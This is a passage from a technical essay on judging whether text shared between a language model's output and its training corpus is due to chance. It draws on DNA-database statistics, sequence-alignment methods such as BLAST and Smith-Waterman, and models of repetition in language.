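Suppose an answer shares a run of seven tokens with a novel of 100,000 tokens. If the investigator compared the answer only with that novel, the E-value is about one millionth under the illustrative model. If they found the novel by searching five trillion tokens, the E-value is about 50. The matching words are the same in both cases, so it is not obvious why the evidence should be weaker in the second.

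Forensic scientists face this problem with DNA databases. *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence* (Donnelly and Friedman, 1999) distinguishes confirmation cases from trawl cases. In a confirmation case, the police already suspect someone, whose DNA then matches a sample from the crime scene. In a trawl case, they have no suspect until a database search finds a match.

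Pawitan (2021), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, illustrates the difference with a card trick. A magician sets one card aside, and a spectator names the ten of diamonds, which is the card set aside. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 52. If the magician had looked through the whole deck for the ten of diamonds, nobody would be impressed.

The National Academies' *Statistical Issues* (1996), a chapter of a US National Research Council report, takes the same view of DNA searches and recommends multiplying the random-match probability by the number of people in the database. The random-match probability is the chance that an unrelated person has the same DNA profile. If it is one in a million and the database holds 1,000 people, the probability of a chance match is at most 0.001. This is the same calculation as an E-value, with people counted instead of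 pairs of starting positions.

An earlier Council report, from 1992, was stricter. It recommended using the database match only to identify a suspect, then testing additional places on the genome and presenting only the new results in court. Donnelly and Friedman give an example in which the first test has a match probability of one in ten million and the second has one in a million. The jury would hear only the second figure, although the two tests together give one in ten trillion. An investigator of text could do something similar by using one set of outputs to find the novel and then comparing a fresh set with that novel alone.

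Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, rejected both the 1992 advice and the idea of reducing the evidence in proportion to the database's size. They measured the evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect left the sample divided by its probability if someone else did. A match is certain in the first case and has probability p in the second, so the ratio is about 1/p, however many people are in the database. It is slightly higher after a search, because the search rules out everyone else in the database.

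Balding and Donnelly applied the multiplication rule to a hypothetical database of everyone on earth. If exactly one person matches, that person must have left the sample. The rule would still make the evidence worthless, because a match was certain to occur somewhere. The National Academies acknowledged that a search covering much of the population needs different treatment. Balding and Donnelly also considered a suspect whom the police found through other evidence. If the police then searched a database and found no further matches, the rule would weaken the case, which would give the defence a reason to request a search.

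Donnelly and Friedman later argued that the 1996 report had addressed the wrong claim. The court has to decide whether the defendant left the sample, not whether someone in the database did. The two claims have different likelihood ratios, but they also have different prior odds, the odds before the DNA evidence. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which take the DNA into account.

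Suppose that one million people are equally likely to have left a sample, 100,000 of them are in the database, and exactly one of those matches. If the match probability is one in ten million, the figures are:

| Claim | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matching person left the sample | 1 to 999,999 | 11.1 million | 11 to 1 |
| Someone in the database left the sample | 1 to 9 | 100 | 11 to 1 |

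The posterior odds are equal because the two claims are the same once everyone else in the database is ruled out. *Forensic Identification* (2012) derives both likelihood ratios from one general formula. *DNA database matches* (2020), a review of the dispute, concludes that the approaches are mathematically equivalent and that the choice between them should depend on the question asked and the information available.

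The size of the search therefore still matters in Balding and Donnelly's approach, through the prior odds. They accepted that the overall case may be much weaker after a trawl if no other evidence points to the suspect. Similarly, an author with independent evidence that a developer used her novel starts with higher prior odds than an investigator who had no reason to suspect that novel before the search. If the novel came out after the model's training ended, the prior odds are zero and the match must have another explanation. Pawitan makes the same point with a database of people who had died before the crime.

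How much the dispute matters in practice depends on the expected number of chance matches. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) argues that Balding's side is right when this number is far below one, as with most DNA profiles, and that the opposing side's caution applies when it is far above one. That caution applies to the seven-token match, for which about 50 chance matches are expected in the whole corpus. Without other evidence, the novel is one of many places where such a match could turn up. Under the illustrative model, the expected number for a thirteen-token match is far below one, so coincidence is not a serious explanation even after a trawl.

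For DNA, the likelihood ratio is 1/p because the person who left the sample is certain to match. A model trained on a novel, however, may write thousands of answers without quoting it, so the probability of a match given training could be far below one. An E-value does not include this probability because it tests only the null hypothesis, as *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure* explains.

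A DNA sample from one person has one source, whereas a phrase may appear in thousands of documents, so a wider search is useful even when the investigator has named the novel in advance. Balding and Donnelly note that finding no other matches can justify a lower estimate of how common a DNA profile is. Likewise, if a phrase appears nowhere in five trillion tokens except in copies of the novel, it is unlikely to be a stock expression, and this inference does not depend on treating tokens as independent.

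Forensic scientists also have better grounds for calculating p. They multiply the frequencies of a person's DNA variants at several places on the genome, and they can check the results against real people. In a database of about 7,000 people described by the National Academies, only one of the 24.5 million pairs matched at four places, and none matched at five or more. The National Academies argued that the reliability of a probability as small as one in ten billion depends on the assumptions behind it, not on its size, in reply to some critics who distrusted any figure that small. The same multiplication fails for text, even on a nine-word stock phrase.

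## Matches with changed, added or missing words

An investigator who accepts near-copies as well as exact copies will find more chance matches, because many different texts count as near-copies of the same passage. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that two random tokens agree half the time, so that each agreement is worth one bit. This is far more pessimistic than the one in a hundred used so far. An exact match of 50 tokens carries 50 bits. If up to five tokens may differ, the number of possible patterns of agreement and difference is

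1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936

where the terms count the ways to place zero to five differences. At even odds, each pattern is as probable as the exact match, so the allowance makes a match about 2.4 million times as likely. That costs 21 bits and leaves about 29. A search of five quadrillion pairs of positions would find about four exact matches by chance, but about ten million with up to five differences.

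If random tokens agree one time in a hundred, an exact 50-token match carries 332 bits. Five differences remove 33 bits of agreement, and allowing them at any position removes another 21, which leaves 278. Allowing edits therefore weakens the evidence most in predictable text, where each matching token contributes few bits.

An edit can also add or drop a token. With three kinds of edit, five edits have up to about 3⁵, or 243, times as many patterns as five substitutions, so a match needs roughly eight more bits to be equally significant.

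A suitable scoring scheme makes these deductions automatically. At even odds of agreement, the +1/−1 scheme is unusable because a random pair scores zero on average. A scheme designed for copies with a tenth of their tokens changed adds log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, for an agreement and subtracts 2.3 bits for a difference. A match with 45 agreements and five differences then scores 26.5 bits. This is slightly below 29 bits because the score also allows for matches of every other length.

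### Finding the best alignment

The Smith-Waterman algorithm, published in 1981, finds the highest-scoring local alignment without listing every pattern of edits. It fills in a grid with a row for each query token and a column for each corpus token. The entry H(i, j) is the best score of any alignment that ends at query token i and corpus token j, or zero if no such alignment has a positive score:

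H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(i, j), H(i−1, j) − g, H(i, j−1) − g }

Here s(i, j) is the score for pairing the two tokens, and g is the penalty for skipping one. The terms after the zero are for pairing the tokens, skipping the query token, and skipping the corpus token. The zero lets a new alignment start anywhere, however badly the preceding text matches.

Suppose the query is "he lit the brass lamp again" and the corpus contains "lit the lamp again". With one point for an agreement and a penalty of one for a difference or a skipped token, the grid is:

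| | lit | the | lamp | again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| brass | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lamp | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| again | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The best alignment ends at the highest entry, 3. Retracing the choices that produced this entry leads back through "lamp", the skipped "brass" and "the" to "lit".

A fixed penalty per token makes a missing eight-word clause cost as much as eight separate omissions, although an editor can remove the clause in one stroke. Affine gap penalties charge α for the first token of a gap and a smaller amount, β, for each further token, so a gap of k tokens costs α + β(k − 1). A common setting for proteins charges 11 for the first letter and 1 for each later one. The algorithm then needs two more grids to record the best alignments that end inside a gap:

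U(i, j) = max { H(i−1, j) − α, U(i−1, j) − β }

V(i, j) = max { H(i, j−1) − α, V(i, j−1) − β }

U(i, j) and V(i, j) replace the last two options in the formula for H.

For the opening case, each grid would have five quadrillion entries. BLAST avoids most of this work by finding short stretches that the two sequences share, called seeds, and extending alignments only from those. It can therefore miss a near-copy whose edits are so close together that they leave no shared stretch long enough to be a seed.

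### When gaps are too cheap

The average score of a random pair of tokens must be negative, but this condition is no longer enough when gaps are allowed, because the algorithm can skip tokens until it reaches an agreement. Arratia and Waterman (1994), in *A Phase Transition for the Score in Matching Random Sequences Allowing Deletions*, analysed schemes that award one point for an agreement and subtract μ for a mismatch and δ for each skipped letter. The best score for aligning two random sequences from end to end, divided by their length, approaches a constant, a(μ, δ), as the sequences grow. The best local score grows as the logarithm of the length if a is negative and in proportion to the length if a is positive.

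For example, two random DNA sequences of 1,000 letters, in which the four letters are equally common, typically share about 650 letters in the same order, with other letters in between. A scheme might forbid mismatches, give one point for each match and subtract half a point for each skipped letter. An alignment of the 650 shared letters skips about 350 letters in each sequence, so it loses 350 points and scores about 300. Sequences twice as long would score about 600, although they are just as unrelated. With text, a scheme like this could give two unrelated documents a high score because words such as "the", "of" and "and" are scattered through both.

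When a is negative, a long alignment rarely has a positive score. The difficult part of Arratia and Waterman's proof was showing that the probability of a positive score falls exponentially with the alignment's length. They used the fact that changing one letter can change the score by only a limited amount, which makes large departures from the average exponentially unlikely. Since two sequences of length n have only n² pairs of starting positions, the best score that arises by chance can grow only logarithmically with n.

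E-values count separate, fairly short matches, so they lose their meaning on the linear side, where gap penalties are so low that the best alignment spans most of both sequences. According to Waterman (1994), the Poisson approximation works on the logarithmic side, while the available result on the linear side is an upper bound on the probability that a score is far from its average. Setting penalties close to the boundary is still tempting, because alignment is especially sensitive to real similarities just on the logarithmic side of it, according to *Local sequence alignments statistics* (Wolfsheimer, Burghardt and Hartmann, 2007).

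### What is proved for gapped alignments

Arratia and Waterman proved that the best score on the logarithmic side lies between b ln n and 2b ln n for some constant b, and conjectured that the upper bound is exact. *A Limit Theorem for Matching Random Sequences Allowing Deletions* (Zhang, 1995) proved the conjecture. The result agrees with the Karlin-Altschul formula, in which the E-value of a match between two sequences of length n equals one at a score of about 2 ln n / λ, so b corresponds to 1/λ. But the growth rate does not give the probability of a score ten or fifty points above the usual one, which a significance test requires.

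No general theorem shows that gapped scores follow a Gumbel distribution, and there is no general formula for their lambda and K. *Applications and statistics for multiple high-scoring segments in molecular sequences* (Karlin and Altschul, 1993) described the distribution of gapped scores as an open problem. Researchers have since derived approximations, but database searches still rely on simulation. The review *The sequence alignment problem* (2026) presents the usual formula with gap penalties included in lambda, a standard practice whose support is mainly empirical.

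An investigator can still obtain a rigorous bound by deriving the scores from probabilities. This requires a model of copying that specifies how often a copyist changes, adds or drops a token. For a given pair of starting positions, the investigator adds up the probabilities of every way copying could produce the corpus text from the query, then divides by the probability of that text under the chance model. If the chance model is true, this ratio averages one, so by the betting argument it reaches 2^x with probability at most 2^(−x). If a gap begins about once in 50 tokens under the copying model, opening one lowers the score by log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits.

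In *A Probabilistic Model of Local Sequence Alignment That Simplifies Statistical Significance Estimation*, Eddy (2008) conjectured that for fully probabilistic models with scores in bits, the best alignment's score follows a Gumbel distribution whose lambda is always ln 2. Simulations with 9,318 models of protein families supported the conjecture. If it holds, lambda does not need to be estimated separately for each model.

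### Estimating lambda and K

The direct way to estimate lambda and K is to align many pairs of random sequences, record the best score from each pair, and fit a Gumbel curve to these scores. NCBI's *The Statistics of PSI-BLAST Scores* describes a test with 10,000 pairs of random proteins, each 1,000 letters long. The best fit had a lambda of 0.252 and a K of 0.035, and the scores followed the curve closely. With M pairs, the relative standard error of lambda is 0.78/√M, which is 0.78 per cent in this test.

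For the same protein scores without gaps, lambda is about 0.318 and K about 0.13. Allowing gaps lowers lambda because each point of score is easier to obtain by chance. At a raw score of 100, using the ungapped constants for a gapped alignment gives an E-value about 200 times too small. BLAST once had a similar problem when it let users choose almost any gap penalties for DNA searches, and with some choices it greatly overstated the significance of matches. Its developers later calculated the proper constants for a fixed list of penalties.

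Olsen and colleagues proposed a faster approach, the island method, which Altschul and others developed further in 2001. Poleksic (2009) explains the procedure in *Island method for estimating the statistical significance of profile-profile alignment scores*. An island is the set of alignments that start from the same cell of the Smith-Waterman grid, and its score is the highest among them. The island method keeps the score of every island that scores above a cut-off c, whereas the direct method keeps only one score from each grid.

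If chance scores thin out at rate λ, those above the cut-off exceed it by 1/λ on average. An average excess of six points therefore gives a lambda of about 1/6. The formula for K is the E-value formula rearranged:

K = R e^(λc) / (B m n)

where R is the number of islands that score at least c in B comparisons of sequences of lengths m and n. The relative standard error of lambda is 1/√R, so many islands give a precise estimate.

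Poleksic applied the method to protein profiles, which are tables of how often each amino acid occurs at each position in a family of proteins. The estimate of lambda fell from 0.192 at a cut-off of 20 to 0.166 at a cut-off of 44, and stayed close to 0.166 at higher cut-offs. The direct method also gave 0.166. Low cut-offs distort the estimate because low-scoring islands are often short alignments without gaps, which follow the ungapped distribution. At a cut-off of 44 there were still 247,162 islands, enough for a standard error of 0.2 per cent.

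Short sequences also distort the estimate because islands run into the ends of the sequences. Researchers can correct for this by adding a border around the region of interest and counting only islands that start inside the region, even if they extend beyond it.

Small errors in λ matter because the E-value depends on it exponentially. Poleksic calculated that a 5 per cent error changes the E-value of a borderline match between profiles by a factor of more than four. In a search of five quadrillion pairs of positions, an E-value of one requires a λS of about 36, so the same error changes the E-value about sixfold. An investigator could use either method with random tokens drawn at their frequencies in the corpus.

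### The far tail

A simulation of 10,000 pairs gives almost no information about scores that occur once in a billion comparisons, which are the scores that matter in a large search. Wolfsheimer and colleagues sampled these rare scores by deliberately generating similar sequences. Their program changed one letter at a time and favoured changes that raised the alignment score. They ran it with several strengths of this bias, then reweighted the results to remove it, which let them measure probabilities down to about 10^(−60).

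High scores were rarer than the Gumbel distribution predicts. Wolfsheimer and colleagues fitted the results by multiplying the Gumbel probability by

exp( −λ₂ (S − S₀)² )

where S₀ is the most common score and λ₂ is a small positive constant. The correction grows with the square of the distance from S₀. With one common set of protein scores and cheap gaps, a score 100 points above S₀ was about one seventh as likely as the uncorrected formula implies for sequences of 300 letters, and about half as likely for sequences of 800.

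For a 100-letter protein searched against a database of about 210,000 sequences, BLAST's formula required a score of 64.8 for an E-value of 10. Under the corrected distribution, a score of 54 gave the same E-value. BLAST's formula was therefore too strict, and a search could miss real relationships. BLAST has since adopted a better correction for sequences of finite length.

The deviation was larger for short sequences and low gap penalties. Without gaps, Wolfsheimer and colleagues detected no deviation for sequences longer than 200 letters. With the lowest gap penalties they tried, even common scores stopped following a Gumbel distribution, presumably because the penalties were close to the level below which scores grow linearly with sequence length. For a 1,000-token answer and reasonably high gap penalties, the error should be modest and should make the evidence look weaker than it is.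 The error should be larger for a 20-token test question. However, Wolfsheimer and colleagues compared pairs of equal length, so their corrections do not apply directly to comparing a short query with an enormous corpus.

### A passage copied in pieces

A model may reproduce several sentences of an article but rewrite the text between them. One gapped alignment could join the sentences, but the gaps might cost more than the next sentence adds. Karlin and Altschul's 1993 paper offers an alternative that uses only ungapped matches, for which lambda and K have exact formulas. It adds the scores of the r best separate matches after adjusting each for the size of the search:

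S* = λS − ln(K m n)

If T is the sum of these adjusted scores, the probability of a total at least that high is approximately

P = e^(−T) T^(r−1) / ( r! (r−1)! )

when T is large. If the investigator decides in advance to accept only matches that occur in the same order in both texts, the evidence is stronger. Random matches can occur in r! orders, so the investigator adds ln r! to T before using the formula.

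Karlin and Altschul compared a chicken protein with one from fowlpox virus and found three matches, with P-values of 0.00047, 0.0012 and 0.0031. Matches like these turn up often in database searches that make tens of thousands of comparisons. Together, the three had a P-value of 5.9 × 10^(−8), or 1.2 × 10^(−8) if they were required to occur in order.

The gain can be similar for text. Suppose a 1,000-token answer shares three separate five-token runs, in the same order, with a 1,400-token document. If random tokens agree one time in a hundred, the P-value for a single five-token run in one such document is about 0.00014. In a corpus of 3.2 billion such documents, about 440,000 would contain a run that long by chance. The expected number of documents with three runs in order is only about 0.1, or about 0.8 with BLAST's correction for choosing among sets of different sizes. With six-token runs,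 the corrected number falls to about 0.000002.

The method treats pieces the same whether they are three words or three pages apart. It also assumes that the pieces are independent. Two software licences may share a dozen phrases in the same order because both follow a standard form, and combining the scores would then exaggerate the evidence.

### BLAST on old newspapers

Vesanto, Nivala and colleagues at the University of Turku used BLAST to search 1.95 million scanned pages for reprinted passages (*Applying BLAST to Text Reuse Detection in Finnish Newspapers and Journals, 1771–1910*, 2017). The scanning software had misread so many letters that reprints seldom shared several intact words in a row. BLAST takes protein sequences as input, so the researchers converted the 23 most common letters into symbols for amino acids and discarded all other characters.

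The search found about 49 million passages longer than 300 characters, in about eight million groups of reprints, and took about 150,000 hours of processor time. In a test on 2,000 documents, BLAST identified 17.7 per cent of the text as reused, compared with 8.0 per cent for the best settings of Passim, an established program that looks for shared words.

*Detecting and Analyzing Text Reuse with BLAST* (Vesanto, 2018) gives the scoring scheme as nine points for each pair of letters that agree and minus five for each pair that differ. If two random letters of Finnish agree about 7 per cent of the time, this scheme has a lambda of about 0.26 and works best for copies in which 75 per cent of the letters agree. That suits the newspapers well, since most of the reprints found agreed at 70 to 90 per cent of positions.

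Vesanto also tried to account for scanning errors by reducing the penalty for pairs of letters that the software often confused. In the first version, many of these pairs had positive scores, and BLAST produced "completely inaccurate results". Chance agreements were enough to extend alignments through unrelated text, as the theory predicts when penalties are too low. Vesanto then limited most of the adjusted scores to zero or less.

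The E-values are harder to defend. Vesanto explains that the probabilities behind a standard protein matrix do not apply to an arbitrary alphabet, and that BLAST's values of lambda and K are preset with the matrix. Amino acids agree by chance about 6 per cent of the time, which would make lambda about 0.29 for the nine-and-minus-five scheme. For a 100-letter passage with 75 agreements, which scores 550, using 0.29 instead of 0.26 makes the E-value hundreds of thousands of times too small. Random letters would be extremely unlikely to produce this match with either value, but the error matters for matches close to the cut-off.

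Neither work reports the E-values of the reprints. Vesanto gives 0.0001 as an example of a cut-off. If BLAST's E-values were accurate, 2,000 searches at that cut-off would produce an average of 0.2 chance matches between them. Vesanto and colleagues checked samples of 50 groups by hand. Among passages of 100 to 149 characters, 14 per cent of the groups in a random sample and 30 per cent of those with the lowest acceptable scores were not real reuse. Unsuitable constants may explain some of these errors, and ordinary similarities between newspaper texts may explain others. All the groups checked at 300 to 350 characters were genuine, and the researchers could trust their longer matches because of this check rather than the E-values.

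## Why ordinary text breaks the random-letter model, and what can replace it

The random-letter model works for strings that nobody would compose. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, includes a canary, a marker string that reveals when benchmark text has reached a model. The canary has 28 symbols from an alphabet of 16, so its probability at a given position in random text is 16^(−28). The expected number of chance occurrences in a trillion characters is about 2 × 10^(−22), so its appearance in a model's output would not plausibly be a coincidence.

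Ordinary sentences don't fit the random-letter model. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched Dolma 3, OLMo 3's training corpus of about six trillion tokens, for 2,000 everyday English sentences that volunteers had written for Tatoeba, a public collection. They found 826 of the sentences there in full.

Barmina and colleagues also took 1,000 sentences from sources outside the training data, excluding any that occurred whole in the corpus. The longest run of tokens that each shared with the corpus averaged 7.3. The random-token model predicts a similar length, six or seven tokens, for sentences of about 13 tokens if two random tokens agree one time in a hundred. But it fails for the long matches that an investigator would report. Eight of the 1,000 sentences shared a run of at least 20 tokens, and one shared a run of 49,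 while the expected number of 20-token runs in the whole experiment under the model is less than 10^(−22).

### How repeats grow with the length of a text

The same failure appears within a single text. Dębowski (2016), in *Maximal Repetition and Zero Entropy Rate*, studies the longest string of characters that occurs at least twice in a text. If the characters were independent, the length of this string would grow as the logarithm of the text's length, like the longest match between two random sequences. In 35 texts in English, French and German, Dębowski found that it grew approximately as a power of the logarithm:

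L ≈ A (log n)^α, with α about 3

Here n is the length of the text and A is a constant. Shuffling the characters, which keeps each letter's frequency but destroys the order, restored the plain logarithm.

For a collection of 35 plays by Shakespeare, the best fit was 0.02498 (log n)^3.136. For the same characters in random order it was 0.4936 (log n)^1.150, with an exponent close to the theoretical value of one. With natural logarithms, the two formulas give these lengths:

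| Length of sample (characters) | Longest repeat in Shakespeare | Longest repeat after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 53 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 94 | 10 |

Each tenfold increase in length adds about two characters to the longest repeat in the shuffled text. In the real text, the first tenfold increase adds 27 characters and the second adds 41. Someone who extrapolated logarithmically from chance matches in a small collection would therefore set the threshold for a large collection too low. Dębowski's formula is no safer for trillions of tokens, because it describes texts millions of times shorter.

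### How many bits a token carries

A simple way to allow for predictable text is to count fewer bits for each matching token. If every token contributes b bits, each additional matching token multiplies the probability of a match by 2^(−b). With K set to one, the expected number of matches of at least L tokens is m n / 2^(bL). The table applies this formula to the search of five trillion tokens for matches to a 1,000-token answer. The bit values are illustrative, and the first row is the random-token model that gave a threshold of nine tokens.

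| Bits per token | Tokens needed for an E-value of 0.01 | Expected matches of 13 tokens or more | Expected matches of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 9 | 5 × 10^(−11) | 5 × 10^(−85) |
| 3 | 20 | 9,100 | 3.5 × 10^(−30) |
| 2 | 30 | 75 million | 4 × 10^(−15) |
| 1 | 59 | 610 billion | 4.4 |

A rule that treats thirteen shared tokens as evidence of copying looks very strict in the first row and useless in the others. At one bit per token, about four exact matches of 50 tokens should occur by chance, so even a match that long is unremarkable.

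Under the random-token model, the near-verbatim match in the opening case had an E-value of about 6 × 10^(−37). At three bits per token, the expected number of 30-token matches with at most two differences is about one in ten million, which is still strong evidence against chance. At two bits it is about 17, which is no evidence against chance. The significance of the match therefore depends on how predictable the passage is.

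According to Dębowski, most estimates put the unpredictability of natural language at about one bit per character, or about four bits per token if a token averages four characters. But this is an average over all text, and long chance matches come mainly from the most predictable parts.

### Set phrases and Markov models

Grammar and set phrases account for many short matches. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) gives the example "two cups on the table". A model may have memorised these five words from a particular document, but any model that has learned English well could also produce them.

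*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) measured how much of a book such short matches cover. Shared runs of five or more words covered an average of 0.9 per cent of a book when it was compared with an unrelated book, and 11.1 per cent when it was compared with 100 pooled outputs that a model had generated for a different book. Pooling probably explains part of the increase, because more text gives more opportunities for a match.

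A Markov model is the simplest chance model that allows for set phrases. In it, the probability of each token depends on the token before it, or on the previous few. Suppose a language has 100 equally common tokens, and each has a usual successor, as "United" has "States". Half the time the usual successor follows, and the rest of the time the next token is chosen at random from all 100.

Two tokens drawn at random from this language still agree one time in a hundred. But once two texts have reached the same token, they agree on the next one with probability

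0.505² + 99 × 0.005² = 0.2575

The first term is the probability that both continue with the usual successor, and the second covers agreement on any of the other 99 tokens. After the first token, each agreement therefore carries about 2 bits instead of 6.6. A nine-token match is about 200 billion times as likely as it would be if calculated from token frequencies alone, and the threshold for an E-value of 0.01 rises from nine tokens to 28.

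For a real language, the investigator would tabulate the probability of each token given the token before it, then square every entry. The largest eigenvalue of the resulting table replaces the collision probability as the factor by which the probability of a match shrinks with each further token. Biologists can achieve something similar by shuffling DNA. NCBI refers to a method that preserves the counts of neighbouring pairs of letters, so the shuffled sequences keep the short-range patterns of the real ones.

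Many set phrases are longer than two tokens, so a realistic model needs more context. Estimating such a model from counts is difficult because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion possible triples, more than the number of tokens in the corpus.

Giving the model more context would not remove the problem that Dębowski measured. Suppose that no token has a probability above some limit c below one, whatever text precedes it. A particular passage of k tokens then has a probability of at most c^k. A text of length n has fewer than n² pairs of positions, so the expected number of repeats of length k is less than n² c^k. This falls below one once k exceeds 2 log n / log(1/c), so the longest repeat can grow no faster than the logarithm of n. Dębowski shows that the argument covers typical hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes from step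 to step and determines which tokens are likely. If the cubed-logarithm growth continues in longer texts, no such model can reproduce it.

Dębowski (2023), in *Repetition and recurrence times*, identifies features of language that the usual theory does not cover. One is burstiness, in which words occur in clusters separated by long gaps. Another is Taylor's law, an empirical rule for how the variance of word counts grows with the amount of text. Under this law, the variance can become arbitrarily large compared with the average count, whereas for independent tokens the ratio stays bounded. A Markov model can correct much of the error due to common phrases, but it represents a text about cryptography and a text about cookery as samples from the same process.

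### Templates, lists and masking

Proteins contain stretches in which a few amino acids make up most of the sequence. According to NCBI, as many as a quarter of the letters in protein sequences lie in such low-complexity regions. Two such regions can align with a very high score because both are rich in the same letters, whatever their order. BLAST therefore runs a program called SEG to find and mask these regions in proteins before the search.

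Text also has low-complexity regions, such as rows of zeros in a table or a phrase that a model repeats over and over. Compression programs can detect them because repetitive text shrinks much more when compressed. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) divided the compressed length of a passage by its original length and called the result its z-complexity. They restricted much of their study of memorisation to passages with a z-complexity above 0.8.

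Barmina and colleagues used a far looser filter, discarding an output only if it compressed to less than a tenth of its length and fewer than half of its visible characters were letters. At most 75 of the 10,000 outputs in any setting met both conditions. When counting long matches, they also ignored any in which a unit of up to 200 characters repeated at least three times with little variation.

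Barmina and colleagues used their filter to remove output with no content, such as a vertical bar on every line, which matches empty tables in any corpus. Duan and colleagues used theirs to look for complex passages that a model had seen only once, because these are more likely to contain sensitive information. They also found that models memorise simple passages after fewer repetitions, so a strict filter discards some of the text that models copy most readily.

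Compression detects repetition within a passage but not across documents. The opening paragraph of a software licence compresses about as well as any other formal prose, although it appears in many files. An alphabetical list of countries repeats little internally, but a reader can guess the sixth name from the first five. Masking misses both, and templates like these were common in the output Barmina and colleagues examined.

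They inspected 100 matching outputs for each model and setting, including the longest partial matches. When Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, received no prompt, about half of its long matches were licences and code. For OLMo 3, 72 of the 100 were coding exercises and code. A model trained partly on Danish text produced formulaic notices of auctions, rentals and the like from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century newspapers. These models had learned the wording from their training data, so the matches were not coincidences. But when the same wording appears in many documents, a match with one of them is weak evidence that the model learned it from that document.

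### Quotations and duplicated documents

Quotation creates exact matches between documents whose authors never read each other's work. Some of the long matches that Barmina and colleagues found after everyday prompts were Bible passages. Quotations also appear in text that should be new to a model. Cooper and colleagues used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a novel published after the Llama 3.1 models were trained, as an example of prose that those models had not seen. They first had to remove its repeated quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

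Adjusting lambda or K cannot correct for quotation, because the matching words come from a common source. The investigator has to find that source, usually by searching the rest of the corpus for the passage. If the passage appears in hundreds of unrelated documents, the investigator can exclude it or attribute it to the original work.

Whole documents also recur, because websites republish the same article and web crawlers collect the same page more than once. Barmina and colleagues found the longest run of tokens that each output shared with the training data. When that run had at least 50 tokens, they counted how often its first 50 occurred in the training data. In Dolma 3, the median count was between 18 and 71, depending on the type of prompt. The copies often appeared next to each other in nearly identical documents.

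If a page has 70 copies, one chance resemblance to it produces 70 matches, so the E-value is again much larger than the probability of finding at least one match. Removing duplicates brings the E-value closer to that probability.

Removing only identical documents is not enough, because an otherwise original page may contain a copied paragraph. In one analysis, Duan and colleagues started from a corpus that already excluded duplicate documents, then removed every sequence that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another. A rule like this removes quotations, templates and some set phrases as well as copies. The investigator should keep a record of what it deletes, because a passage with 70 copies is more likely to have reached the model than a passage with one.

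### Scoring the matched passage

Set phrases, templates and famous quotations are all easy to predict for someone who has read widely. A language model can estimate how easy, so the investigator can use one as the chance model. This reference model need not be the model under investigation. The score of a matching passage x is its improbability in bits:

s(x) = −log₂ P(x)

P(x) is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The token "America" might add a tenth of a bit to −log₂ P(x) when it follows "the United States of", while an unusual surname might add fifteen bits.

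A reference model scores the particular passage that the investigator has found, whereas the collision probability is an average over both texts. The collision probability gives the total number of matches to expect when neither the query nor the corpus is known in advance, and it assigns the same E-value to every match of the same length.

Suppose that one per cent of the query and one per cent of the corpus are boilerplate from the same template, with half a bit per token, and that all other text has six bits per token. The average is about 5.9 bits per token, which would make a chance match of 50 tokens virtually impossible. But in one of every 10,000 pairs of positions, both positions are in boilerplate, which gives 5 × 10^11 such pairs. Fifty tokens of boilerplate carry only 25 bits, so about 15,000 chance matches of that length should occur.

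An investigator who knows only the correct total would have to dismiss every 50-token match, including one in original prose. Scoring the matched passage distinguishes the match in original prose, which at 300 bits is too improbable to be a coincidence, from the boilerplate match, which at 25 bits is worthless as evidence.

Dębowski's later paper gives the theory behind the distinction. Kac's lemma states that if a text comes from a process whose statistics do not change over time, the average wait before a passage x recurs is 1/P(x), where P(x) is the probability of that passage. The wait before any passage at all recurs depends mainly on the most predictable passages, so a language can be fairly unpredictable on average and still contain very long repeats.

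The E-value formula carries over with little change. Choose any starting point in the query and read forward until the score first reaches s bits. Every match from that point with a score of at least s must contain this stretch, which has a probability of at most 2^(−s) at any given place in the corpus. Adding up over m starting points and n places gives

E ≤ m n / 2^s

This is the earlier formula with K set to one, but it holds for any query, however repetitive or unusual, as long as the reference model does not underestimate how often unrelated writers would produce the passage. In the search of five trillion tokens, a passage still needs about 59 bits for an E-value of 0.01. That might take fifteen tokens of original prose or more than a hundred tokens of a licence.

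OLMoTrace uses a basic version of this idea to decide which matches to show. An answer may share hundreds of runs of tokens with the training data. The tool discards runs that lie inside a longer match, cross the end of a sentence, or begin or end in the middle of a word. For each remaining run, it calculates a unigram probability by multiplying the training-data frequencies of the run's tokens. It keeps the runs with the lowest probabilities, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, which is 23 runs for an answer of average length (458 tokens).

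Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest runs, then ranked runs by unigram probability instead. They compared the two rules on 98 conversations, using the language model GPT-4o to judge whether the retrieved documents were relevant. Ranking by unigram probability raised the proportion of top-ranked documents judged relevant from 57 to 64 per cent. A short run of rare words was apparently more informative than a longer run of common ones.

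The unigram probability still treats tokens as independent, so it works better for ranking matches than for calculating their significance. It gives "lorem ipsum dolor sit amet", the printers' filler text, a very low probability because the words are rare elsewhere, although the phrase appears on many unfinished web pages. Liu and colleagues considered using the frequencies of pairs and triples of tokens, which would correct some of these errors, but found them too difficult to compute and store in advance.

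### How much context the reference model should see

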